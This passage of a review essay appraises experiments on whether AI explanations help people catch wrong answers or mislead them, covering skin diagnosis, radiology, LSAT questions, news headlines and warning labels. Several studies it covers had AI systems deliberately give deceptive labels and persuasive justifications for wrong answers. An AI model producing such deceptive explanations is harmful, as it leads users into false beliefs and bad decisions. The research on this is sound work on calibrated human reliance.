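Khanna and colleagues assume in their model that explanations of wrong advice are, on average, as good as explanations of right advice, but they never measured this. The closest check is *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), in which high-school graduates judged an AI's answers to problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Half the answers were wrong. Some participants read the AI's reasoning trace, the intermediate text it had produced before answering. Others read an argument for the answer that a second AI wrote afterwards. After each judgment, participants rated whether the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer.

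The paper reports how often people accepted the answers, and its other figures imply how many of those answers were right.

| | Text rated helpful | Text rated unhelpful |
|---|---|---|
| *Reasoning trace* | | |
| Answers people accepted | 87% | 36% |
| Answers that were right | 55% | 44% |
| *Argument for the answer* | | |
| Answers people accepted | 69% | 50% |
| Answers that were right | 51% | 47% |

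Roughly as the model predicts, people accepted far more answers when they found the accompanying text helpful, although answers with texts rated helpful were right only slightly more often. But people rated the text after judging the answer, so they may have called it helpful because they had already accepted the answer.

Researchers can isolate the effect of presentation by changing the explanation and keeping the answer the same. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) varied how much uncertainty the explanations expressed and how long they were. People were more confident in the AI's answer when the explanation sounded more certain or was longer, which is direct evidence that presentation affects belief. Trusting hedged answers less is sensible if the AI hedges when it is likely to be wrong, but trusting longer explanations more is harder to justify.

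Training may also make errors harder to spot. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measured how well raters could tell right answers from wrong ones after reading a model's justification. It tested a small open model, Tulu 3.1, on school arithmetic problems at several stages of its training. Raters accepted some of the model's wrong answers when they saw the answer alone. When they also read its justifications, they caught 72% of such errors before a stage called preference optimization, which trains a model towards the preferred answer in each of many pairs, and 60% after it. Raters also tended to be worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when the model was more accurate, mainly because of how they judged its wrong answers.

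However, the raters in those tests were other AI models. In a check with 19 undergraduates, people judged 83.6% of answers correctly without justifications and 80.9% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The same paper also gives a reason to doubt that fluency is the main problem, because the information given to raters seemed to matter more than how well the text was written. Rewriting justifications to be simpler, more formal or better organised had small and inconsistent effects. When the researchers marked which factual claims a stronger model had found to be false, raters improved on every model and dataset tested.

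Fluent explanations can help people catch errors. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, participants answered 72.5% of questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, correctly with AI explanations and 48.5% with the AI's answer alone. When the AI was wrong, people who read its explanations found the right answer 47.5% of the time, more often than with any other kind of help in the study. LSAT questions usually contain the facts needed to answer them, so readers can check the AI's reasons against the text. That may be why the explanations helped, but the study didn't vary whether people could check the reasons.

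### When readers can't check the reasons

People who can't judge an answer may judge the explanation for it instead. To study this situation, Palod and colleagues chose people who knew enough science to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem, with 25 people in each group.

| | Answer only | Answer and argument for it |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 60.4% | 74.0% |
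| Wrong answers accepted | 54.2% | 58.0% |
| Judgments that were correct | 53.8% | 58.3% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that such explanations persuade people without informing them. Their results don't clearly support this, since acceptance rose by 13.6 points for right answers and by only 3.8 for wrong ones. They also write that explanations increased "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, but that share was highest (47.3%) in the group that saw no explanation. Each acceptance rate is based on only about 100 judgments, and the main analysis has no significance tests, so the study doesn't show whether the explanations informed people or just made them more willing to accept the AI's answers.

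The participants' own ratings of their knowledge fit the idea better. Among people who read the argument for the answer, those who said they knew how to solve a problem judged the AI correctly 76.9% of the time, compared with 51.2%, about chance, for those who said they couldn't solve it. But people who couldn't solve the problem did no better without the argument (46.7%), so there is no clear sign that it misled them. Knowledge also wasn't randomly assigned, so other differences could explain the gap. In the innovation competition and the bird study, people seemed to go along with reasons more readily when they couldn't check them, but the harder-to-check reasons also differed in other ways. A direct test would give half the readers a way to check the reasons, such as a reference book, and compare how many false reasons each half believed.

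Reading material can raise people's confidence even if it isn't an explanation. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people who checked factual claims with no help had low confidence throughout. With AI explanations or retrieved passages, average confidence in wrong judgments was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Retrieved passages raised confidence more than AI explanations did. Students in Teng and colleagues' study also became more confident after reading either kind of explanation. People who know little about a topic may feel better informed just because they have read something relevant.

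### Is any reason enough?

A 1978 experiment suggests that a reason can persuade people even when it has no content. The psychologist Ellen Langer and two colleagues had an experimenter ask to go ahead of people at a university photocopier. When the favour was small, 60% agreed to a plain request, 94% agreed when the experimenter claimed to be in a rush, and 93% agreed when the experimenter gave the empty reason "because I have to make copies". Langer's team concluded that people often respond to the form of a reason without thinking about its content.

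In the same experiment, the empty reason made no difference when the favour was larger, with 24% of people agreeing whether they heard it or no reason at all, compared with 42% for the real reason. The groups were also small. For the small favour, the empty reason raised agreement from 9 people out of 15 to 14 out of 15, and an exact test gives a p-value of about .08. In a partial replication in 1985, Valerie Folkes found that compliance depended on what the reason was. People were less willing to help someone who just didn't feel like waiting, which suggests they paid attention to the reason. Letting a stranger use a photocopier is also a matter of politeness, so it differs from accepting a diagnosis, which requires believing that something is true.

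In 2019, Malin Eiband and colleagues applied the idea to software by testing *placebic explanations*, which look like justifications but convey no information. They split 30 people into three groups, which used a prototype food recommender with no explanation, an empty one or a real one. They found that empty explanations might produce about as much trust as real ones. But with about ten people per group, they couldn't have detected a moderate difference, so the similarity is weak evidence that content doesn't matter.

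Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, tested what they call bogus explanations, which sound plausible but have nothing to do with how the AI reached its answer. Eighty people guessed whether old Eurovision songs had come first or last in the contest. They then saw a supposed AI's predictions, which were right half the time, and could change their answers. Half the participants also saw a reason for each prediction, which ChatGPT had written around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics.

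The researchers report that people given bogus explanations trusted the AI more but followed it less. Neither difference is well supported.

| | No explanation | Bogus explanation |
|---|---|---|
| People who switched to the AI's answer at least once | 10 of 40 | 7 of 40 |
| Average rate of switching when the AI disagreed | 8% | 8% |
| Median trust, from −2 to 2 | −0.55 | −0.22 |

Spillner and colleagues found no statistical differences between the groups in switching answers or in how people saw the AI, and only 31 of the 80 participants answered the trust questionnaire. The group with explanations had also done better on its own beforehand, with 70% right compared with 63%, so its members had a little more reason to keep their answers. None of the participants who commented on the explanations noticed that some mentioned information the AI supposedly didn't have, such as the singer's delivery,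 although the researchers had told participants that the AI knew only the artist, country and lyrics.

People may not have read the explanations closely enough to notice the errors. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) hid an instruction inside an explanation, telling readers to choose the option the AI had advised against. Of those who saw it, 87% didn't follow it. However, the AI had agreed with everyone's first choice in that case, and people spent only about half as long on its advice when it agreed with them. They might have read more carefully when it disagreed.

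In one study, people predicted which university students would drop out, helped by an AI whose explanations showed how much each fact about a student had influenced it. When the AI disagreed with someone's first choice, written explanations multiplied the odds of switching to its answer by 6.5, compared with no explanation (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 21.7). Bar charts multiplied the odds by 4.9, and coloured highlights had no clear effect. All three formats gave the same kind of information, so the format itself seems to affect whether people switch. The estimate for written explanations applies to people with no previous experience of AI, and the analysis was exploratory. In that group, people who read written explanations switched 77% of the time when the AI was right and 73% of the time when it was wrong.

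None of this shows whether a reason persuades people through its content or just by being there. To find out, a study has to compare a plausible explanation with an empty one of similar form, attached to the same wrong answer. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) did this with 14 AI models that graded answers. When a model had firmly rejected a wrong answer shown alone, it accepted that answer 36% to 39% of the time with a plausible explanation added, but 10% of the time with text that gave no support. Deliberately persuasive explanations worked no better than plain ones. For these AI judges, plausible content mattered much more than the presence of text. People may behave differently, but the same design would work just as well with them.

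### False labels on news headlines

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, tested whether the logic of an explanation affects people. 589 Americans each rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI labelled the headline true or false, and participants could revise their rating. Sometimes the AI deceptively labelled a false headline true or a true one false. Half the participants saw only the labels. The others also read a reason written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model.

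The published regression implies these average final ratings:

| | Label only | Label and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| False headline, honest label | 1.68 | 1.61 |
| False headline, deceptive label | 2.39 | 2.64 |
| True headline, honest label | 3.62 | 3.77 |
| True headline, deceptive label | 2.61 | 2.36 |

Deceptive labels alone caused most of the shift in belief. They raised belief in false headlines by 0.7 points and lowered belief in true ones by one point. Adding deceptive explanations had a modest further effect, moving belief another quarter of a point in the wrong direction in both cases. The reported effects of 0.32 (p = .009) and −0.72 (p = .0001) look larger, but they are interaction terms. The first, for example, is the difference between what an explanation adds to a deceptive label and what it adds to an honest one.

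Another 610 people rated trivia statements in the same way. Deceptive labels alone shifted their ratings by more than a point, and adding explanations didn't significantly increase the shift. It isn't clear why the results for trivia differed from those for the other statements. People may have known so little about the trivia that the label was enough to persuade them.

Danry and colleagues also conclude that deceptive explanations are more persuasive than honest ones. Ratings of headlines moved by an average of 0.68 points after deceptive explanations and 0.39 after honest ones. This comparison wasn't preregistered, and it has the same problem as Khanna and colleagues' measure of revision. People who already doubt a false headline have little room to change their rating when an honest AI agrees with them, and more room when a deceptive explanation contradicts them.

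The researchers sorted the explanations by whether they were *logically valid*, meaning that if the reason were true, the label would have to be correct. Suppose a headline claims that a town has banned bicycles. "This is true because the council outlawed cycling on every street" would be valid, even if the council did no such thing. "This is true because cyclists cause accidents" would be invalid, because cyclists could cause accidents without the town banning bicycles.

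Invalid explanations were less effective than valid ones at making people believe false headlines (coefficient −0.35, p = .02). For true headlines, validity made no significant difference, so a poor argument seemed to discredit a true story about as well as a good one. The researchers take the first result as a limit on Langer's idea that any reason will do, at least when an AI tries to make people believe something false.

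That would be important if true, but the evidence is weak. The study used only 28 headlines, each with one deceptive explanation, so the headlines with valid explanations may have differed from the others in ways unrelated to logic. The paper also says the analysis covers only ratings made after an explanation, but its table lists all 11,780 headline ratings. If the table is right, about half the data came from people who never read the explanations. A stronger test would use both a valid and an invalid explanation for every headline, assigned at random.

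### Explanations that outlast a correction

An explanation may also persuade by giving people a causal story, which they can keep believing after the evidence for it is discredited. Psychologists call this *belief perseverance*. In an experiment published in 1980, Craig Anderson, Mark Lepper and Lee Ross gave people two case histories suggesting either that risk-takers make better firefighters or that they make worse ones, then told them the cases were fictitious. Many people still believed in the link, and writing an explanation for it seemed to help the belief survive.

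Participants in the firefighter experiment came up with their own reasons, whereas a user of an AI system only reads the reasons it provides. Gajos and Mamykina's participants learned little from explanations that came with an answer, which suggests that many readers don't process such explanations deeply enough to form a lasting belief. A tutor that makes students work through its reasoning would be closer to the firefighter experiment.

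People sometimes keep relying on wrong information they have only read, even after it is corrected. In 1994, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, but a later correction stated that the closet had been empty. Many readers still used the paint and gas to explain details of the fire. They did so less often if the correction gave them another cause, such as arson. People may be reluctant to give up an explanation if that leaves them with none.

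In the *misinformation effect*, wrong information that people receive after an event can make their memory of the event less accurate. In a 1978 study by Elizabeth Loftus, David Miller and Helen Burns, people watched slides in which a car stopped at a sign. Some then answered a question that mentioned the wrong sign. When later asked to choose between two slides, 41% of this group picked the one they had seen, compared with 75% of people whose question had mentioned the right sign.

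Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza argued in 1985 that choosing a false detail suggested in a question doesn't prove that it overwrote the true one in memory. Some people never notice the original detail, so they naturally choose the suggested one. When the test offered the original item and a completely new one, but not the suggested item, misled people did about as well as everyone else.

The same doubt applies to the building study, where people who had read wrong explanations described the styles less well afterwards. The false reasons may have damaged people's memory of the original descriptions, or they may have filled gaps where people remembered nothing. To test which happened, researchers could ask each participant to choose between the original feature of a style and a feature that neither text had mentioned. If people who had read false reasons still did worse, those reasons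 probably damaged their memory of the original.

Belief perseverance needs a different test. The students in Khanna and colleagues' study saw the right drug after every case, which corrected the AI's answer but not its reasons. Someone could learn that atorvastatin was the wrong choice for one patient and still believe a false claim about what the drug does. Researchers would have to tell people that a particular explanation was false, wait, and then give them a new case with a wrong answer that only someone who still believed the explanation would choose.

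## Who resists wrong explanations, and what helps?

People seem to resist a wrong explanation best when checking it takes less work than doing the task. Knowledge should make checking easier, but the evidence that doctors resist explanations that mislead the public is weaker than it looks. Those doctors had very few right answers to begin with, so wrong explanations could not lower their scores much. Some evidence supports asking people to judge before they see the AI's answer. A standard warning that the AI can make mistakes had no detectable effect in a randomised trial, and most other remedies are still proposals.

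### Lay people, doctors and medical students

The skin-image study by Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students, who typed as many as three possible diagnoses for each photograph from a set covering many skin diseases. Like the 623 lay people, who were asked to tell melanomas from harmless moles, they each saw 12 photographs with one of the same four kinds of AI help. Some participants judged each photograph before seeing the AI's answer. The others saw the AI's answer straight away, then reconsidered the photograph with that answer hidden.

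Lay people who judged first went from 69.7% to 75.8% correct with the AI's help. Their accuracy rose by 11.1 points on harmless moles but only 0.5 points on melanomas, so the AI mostly reduced false alarms. Written explanations led to the largest gain when the AI was right (13.4 points) and the largest loss when it was wrong (21.1 points). The gap between the two was significantly wider than with the prediction alone (p = .032 before correction for multiple tests).

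GPT-4V wrote these explanations for diagnoses that another model had made. The researchers gave it each diagnosis and asked for short bullet points listing only criteria it was certain of. When the diagnosis was wrong, GPT-4V's explanation still supported it. For one harmless but irregular mole that the other model had called melanoma, the explanation listed the mismatch between the mole's two halves. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt may have encouraged a confident tone, so explanations from a prompt that allowed doubt might have misled fewer people.

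The physicians had a much harder task. Working alone, they listed the right disease first in only 11.5% of cases, while the AI was right in about 79%.

| Average gain in accuracy with the AI's help, in points | Lay people | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +4.8 | +25.8 |
| Heatmap | +5.5 | +21.6 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +21.0 |
| Written explanation | +7.7 | +17.7 |

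The ranking of the four kinds of help in one column is the reverse of the ranking in the other. But physicians' gains from written explanations and from the prediction alone did not differ significantly (the interval for the difference runs from 21 points worse to 4 points better). The lay people's difference of 2.9 points wasn't significant either (p = .10).

When the AI was wrong, physicians' accuracy changed by no more than about 2 points, whichever kind of help they received. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians relied on their own expertise and resisted the AI's errors.

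### Did the physicians really resist?

Wrong advice can lower people's accuracy only on cases they would otherwise have got right. About half of the physicians gave a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice, and each saw two or three cases with wrong advice, or roughly 190 such cases in total. If they were right 11.5% of the time on those cases too, they started with about 22 right answers, or five or six for each kind of help. Switching from a wrong diagnosis to the AI's wrong diagnosis would not have changed a physician's score.

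The researchers also counted "deferential" participants, who never got a case right when the AI was wrong. Physicians were 6.7 percentage points less likely to be deferential than medical students (p = .037), and people who knew more about skin disease were 7.3 points less likely than people who knew less (p = .005). The students did the same task as the physicians, so they are a better comparison group than lay people.

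But the measure does not separate deference from lack of knowledge. Someone who ignored the AI and got those cases wrong would still count as deferential. At 11.5% accuracy, nearly three-quarters of physicians would fit the definition without looking at the AI. Students may have scored worse on the measure because they knew less dermatology, whether or not they followed the AI more.

The same problem affects the finding that deferential lay people were less accurate to begin with (65.8% compared with 72.5%), a gap of less than one photograph out of 12. People were classed as deferential only if they got both of two particular photographs wrong, so the definition alone could produce much of the gap.

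The preprint's regression doesn't show resilience rising steadily with clinical experience. People with 10 to 20 years of experience were 16 points less likely to be deferential than people with one to three years, but people with more than 20 years were only 3 points less likely, and that estimate is very imprecise. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the study from the lead author's department, nevertheless describes resilience as rising in step with experience.

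A better test would count how often people adopted the AI's wrong answer, as Teng and colleagues did when they measured commission errors. It would also show whether physicians had been sceptical or had started out wrong.

### Why did competent students lose more?

In Khanna and colleagues' subgroup results, competent but unsure students lost most when the AI was wrong, which seems to contradict the idea that expertise protects people. The way the two teams measured harm may explain most of this. In all three groups studied, the size of the loss depended partly on how much people had to lose. Competent students had put many of their points on the right drug, so a misleading explanation could take those points away. The physicians rarely ranked the right disease first. Lay people were right about 70% of the time alone, on a question with only two answers, and they lost a lot.

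The comparisons also differ. Khanna and colleagues measured the effect of adding an explanation to wrong advice, while the claim about physicians concerns the combined effect of wrong advice and an explanation. A closer match is the comparison between physicians who saw written explanations and those who saw only the prediction. When the AI was wrong, those who saw explanations did 2.8 points better, with an interval from 9.3 points worse to 14.9 points better. The 4.9-point loss in the drug experiment is well within that interval, so the two studies may not disagree.

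The participants differed too. "Competent" in the drug experiment meant above the median for a class of students, none of whom had years of practice. I expect real experts to resist a false argument better, but showing this would require a task that both experts and novices often get right without help.

### Step-by-step reasons for radiologists

Explanations can improve experts' decisions. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, dermatologists saw the same 16 images twice, first with the AI's prediction alone and then with explanations that named the features they normally look for. Their accuracy rose 2.8 points with the explanations, though some of that gain could have come from seeing the images a second time. Individually, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

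In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner comparison with 101 US radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from short descriptions and scans, answering in free text. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's output as either a short answer with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

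| | Short answer | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's own accuracy | 75% | 65% (first choice) | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points (95% confidence interval) | +5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | +2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |
| Right diagnoses followed, with a correct explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right diagnoses followed, with an incorrect explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
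| Wrong diagnoses followed | 25.0% or 30.6% | 63.3% or 80.0% | 30.4% |

Where the last row gives two figures, the first is for correct explanations and the second for incorrect ones. The step-by-step format never produced a correct explanation for a wrong diagnosis.

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning scored 7.2 points higher than those who saw the short answer (p = .040). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the AI's errors. The last row doesn't support that conclusion, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with the short answer.

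The gain seems to have come from cases where the AI was right. With step-by-step reasoning, the AI got 16 of the 20 cases right instead of 15, and going by the published percentages, radiologists followed about 92% of its right diagnoses instead of 89%. That gives each radiologist about 14.8 right answers on those cases instead of 13.3, a difference of roughly 7 percentage points, which can account for the whole advantage.

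The researchers tried to separate the effect of the format from that of the AI's accuracy. In a regression that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, step-by-step reasoning still beat the short answer (p = .016). But when they kept only the cases on which all three formats were equally right or wrong, the scores were 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning and 89.6% with the short answer, and the difference was no longer significant. Dropping cases also reduced the test's power.

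In the same study, radiologists accepted right diagnoses 94.0% of the time when the step-by-step reasoning was wrong and 90.8% of the time when it was correct. In the other two formats, they accepted right diagnoses about 9 to 13 percentage points less often when the explanation was wrong. The correct and wrong explanations accompanied different cases, so case difficulty could explain these differences, but there is no sign that radiologists reliably rejected a right diagnosis because the step-by-step reasoning contained an error.

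The list of five did worst at protecting doctors from errors, even though it offered alternatives. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list makes doctors feel it covers every plausible diagnosis. The list was also slightly longer than the step-by-step text (209 words compared with 189), so more text didn't by itself make doctors more careful.

### Easy and hard decisions

Two experiments measured over-reliance more directly and seem to reach opposite conclusions. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) found that explanations made people less likely to accept wrong answers on hard mazes, but had no observable effect of this kind on easy or medium ones. On hard mazes, explanations also raised accuracy compared with the AI's prediction alone, although that analysis was exploratory.

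Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, found the reverse. Their 200 participants read short biographies and chose each person's profession from five options, such as surgeon or professor. Everyone saw an AI's prediction, and about half also saw highlights on the words that had counted most for or against it. The highlights reduced over-reliance on the AI when decisions were easy, but this benefit disappeared as decisions became harder, and the highlights might have increased over-reliance on the hardest ones.

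The researchers hadn't expected this. They had predicted more over-reliance on hard decisions and no effect on easy ones, because people could make those without help.

The two teams meant different things by "hard". A hard maze takes longer to solve, but it has a clear solution, and following a proposed route is quicker than finding one. A hard biography takes no longer to read than an easy one, but more than one profession seems plausible. Zhang and colleagues measured this by asking people to classify the biographies without AI. If *a* is the share who chose the most popular answer, the difficulty is:

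1 − (*a* − 0.2) / 0.8

The score is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when answers are spread evenly over the five professions. The biographies ranged from 0.10, where 92% of people gave the same answer, to 0.66, where 47% did. A biography counted as easy when people agreed on the answer, even if that answer was wrong.

Highlights could expose an error in an easy biography because the reader already had a good idea of the person's profession. Suppose a biography clearly describes a surgeon who also teaches, and the AI predicts "professor" and highlights the word "students". The reader can see that this word led the AI to the wrong answer. If the biography doesn't make the profession clear, the same highlight looks like a reason to choose "professor".

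This benefit is limited, since people need the least help with decisions they find easy. Zhang and colleagues also analysed only the biographies that the AI got wrong, so they couldn't show whether the highlights made people reject the AI's correct answers too, which would have cancelled some of the benefit.

### When is checking worth the effort?

Both results are consistent with the idea that an explanation helps only if it lets people check the answer with less effort than it would take to work it out themselves. For an easy maze, an explanation can't save much effort because solving the maze is already quick. For an ambiguous biography, a highlighted word doesn't settle the question.

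A rough calculation shows what the condition depends on. Suppose an AI is wrong 20% of the time, an uncaught error costs ten minutes to put right, and checking the reasons catches nine errors in ten. The average saving from a check is then:

0.2 × 0.9 × 10 = 1.8 minutes

Checking is worth doing if it takes less than 1.8 minutes. That limit falls to 12 seconds if the reader knows so little that checking catches only one error in ten, and accepting the answer may then be sensible. It also falls to about 11 seconds if the reader is an expert but the AI is wrong only 2% of the time. People may therefore stop reading an AI's reasons because the AI has become good, and then miss the errors it still makes.

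This sum leaves out false alarms, in which a careful reader rejects a right answer after finding a flaw in the reason given for it. A thorough check has to cover the answer as well as the reason.

In the skin experiment, lay people had read a short guide to the signs of melanoma and could see from the photograph whether the two halves of a mole matched. But they couldn't easily tell whether a slight mismatch mattered. According to Xu and colleagues, the explanations rarely invented features and often cited ones that were only partly present or unclear. A reader can confirm that kind of claim without learning whether the diagnosis is right.

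Explanations had a better chance of helping on the law-school questions in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, because the facts needed to test the AI's argument were usually on the page. None of these experiments varied both the effort needed to check an explanation and the reader's knowledge, so the condition is a plausible but unconfirmed account of the pattern.

### Judging first

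In a preprint by Xu and colleagues, people who judged first and people who saw the AI's diagnosis first were almost equally accurate after both rounds. Lay people who judged first ended 0.5 points ahead (interval from 1.7 points behind to 2.6 ahead), and physicians who judged first ended 2 points behind (9.1 behind to 5.0 ahead). These results are more mixed than the "clear evidence" Xu and colleagues claim for having clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's.

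Overall accuracy is not a sensitive measure here, because the AI was wrong on only two of the lay people's 12 photographs. If judging first raised accuracy on those two by 5 points, the average would rise by less than 1 point. The share of deferential people is more useful for comparing the two orders than for comparing doctors with students, since random assignment should have made the groups given each order equally skilled. Among lay people, that share was 8.4 points higher on average when the AI came first.

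The researchers tested this difference separately for each kind of help. None of the four results was significant (p-values from .067 to .170), but all four differences were in the same direction. With about 310 people per order, the 8.4-point gap has a standard error of roughly 4 points, so a single test of all participants would probably have given a p-value just below .05. I read this as moderate evidence that seeing the AI first makes lay people more likely to go along with its errors.

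The evidence on physicians is much more limited. Columbia DBMI quotes lead author Orson Xu as saying that written explanations shown first produced "particularly strong deference" among physicians. In the preprint, the increase in deference was 19 points before adjustment and 12 points after it (p = .15), with only about 19 physicians in each group.

The experiment with trainee teachers also favoured judging first, as its title states. But judging first doesn't always protect people from being misled. In the drug experiment, every student committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, yet those who had ranked the right drug first still gave up much of their belief in it after wrong advice. Judging first may also make people resist good advice, because they hold on to their first answer. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software in which early suggestions made doctors more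 accurate, while suggestions that arrived after they had formed a hypothesis helped very little.

### Warnings that the AI can make mistakes

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the most common remedy, a warning, in a randomised trial. They gave 186 fourth-year medical students three cases, each written to fit two diagnoses. After a student chose one, a message attributed to ChatGPT explained why the other was correct. Half of the conditions included a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that users should check important information.

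Students changed their diagnosis 15.3% of the time without the warning and 15.9% with it (odds ratio 1.09, confidence interval 0.46 to 2.59). That interval corresponds to a switching rate with the warning of about 8% to 32%, so the warning could have halved the rate or doubled it. The trial found no sign that the warning worked, but the estimate is too imprecise to support the word "fail" in the title.

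The students also relied little on the AI's advice, so the warning had little reliance to reduce. They gave the advice about half the weight that people gave advice in an earlier meta-analysis, and Kıyak and colleagues think its credibility was already so low that it could hardly fall further. The students had all made their own judgments before seeing the AI's, which may have made them less willing to change their minds. The same warning might have a larger effect on people who see the AI's answer straight away and tend to trust it.

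The cases had no single right answer, so the trial couldn't show whether a warning improves accuracy. There is reason to doubt that it would, because a warning beside every answer doesn't identify the wrong ones. If it made people more sceptical of every answer, they would reject more good advice as well as more errors. With an AI that is usually right, the loss of good advice could easily be the larger effect.

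Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those who saw the warning explained why they disagreed with the AI, compared with 51% of those who didn't (p = .059). If that difference is real, the warning prompted some students to think about the AI's argument, even though it didn't change their answers.

### Proposals that still need trials

Khanna and colleagues would show explanations only to less competent doctors, whereas Xu and colleagues would be most careful about showing persuasive prose to the people who know least. These proposals conflict, but the data behind them are similar. Compared with the prediction alone, written explanations helped lay people by 4.8 points when the AI was right and hurt them by 6.5 points when it was wrong. By the same formula as for the drug experiment, the explanations help on average if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time, and this AI was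 right 83% of the time.

So less knowledgeable people may gain most on average from explanations and still be badly misled by wrong ones. The better policy depends on how much worse a missed melanoma is than an unnecessary doctor's visit. Neither team randomly assigned people to receive explanations selectively or every time, so both proposals rest on comparing subgroups or separate experiments.

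Xu and colleagues also suggest showing lay people similar images, which might encourage them to compare cases instead of accepting a story. In their experiment, though, similar images came with a larger loss than the prediction alone when the AI was wrong. In the bee study, similar photographs made people more likely to copy the AI's errors. Another suggestion is to show how uncertain the AI is about each case. That may help, but lay people who saw only a prediction with a confidence figure still lost 14.6 points when the prediction was wrong.

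*The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, MIT News) describes a design in which the user first gives a diagnosis and the AI then points out other conditions to consider. The AI would widen the search instead of arguing for one answer. The radiologists' trouble with the list of five is a reason to test the design carefully, although they saw the list before committing to a diagnosis.

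Training is appealing if knowledge makes advice easier to check. The physicians in Pakistan did worse with flawed recommendations despite their training, but all of them had taken the same course, so we can't tell from that trial how much the training helped, if at all. To measure its effect, researchers would need to randomly assign the training and then give everyone the same mix of right and wrong advice, with explanations.

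Such a trial should also compare training on how AI fails, which might make people generally suspicious, with training on the subject itself, which might help them see which argument is false. Contrastive explanations taught people more about choosing exercises, so they could be one way to build subject knowledge. Buçinca and colleagues didn't test whether the people who learned from these explanations were better at spotting a false one later.
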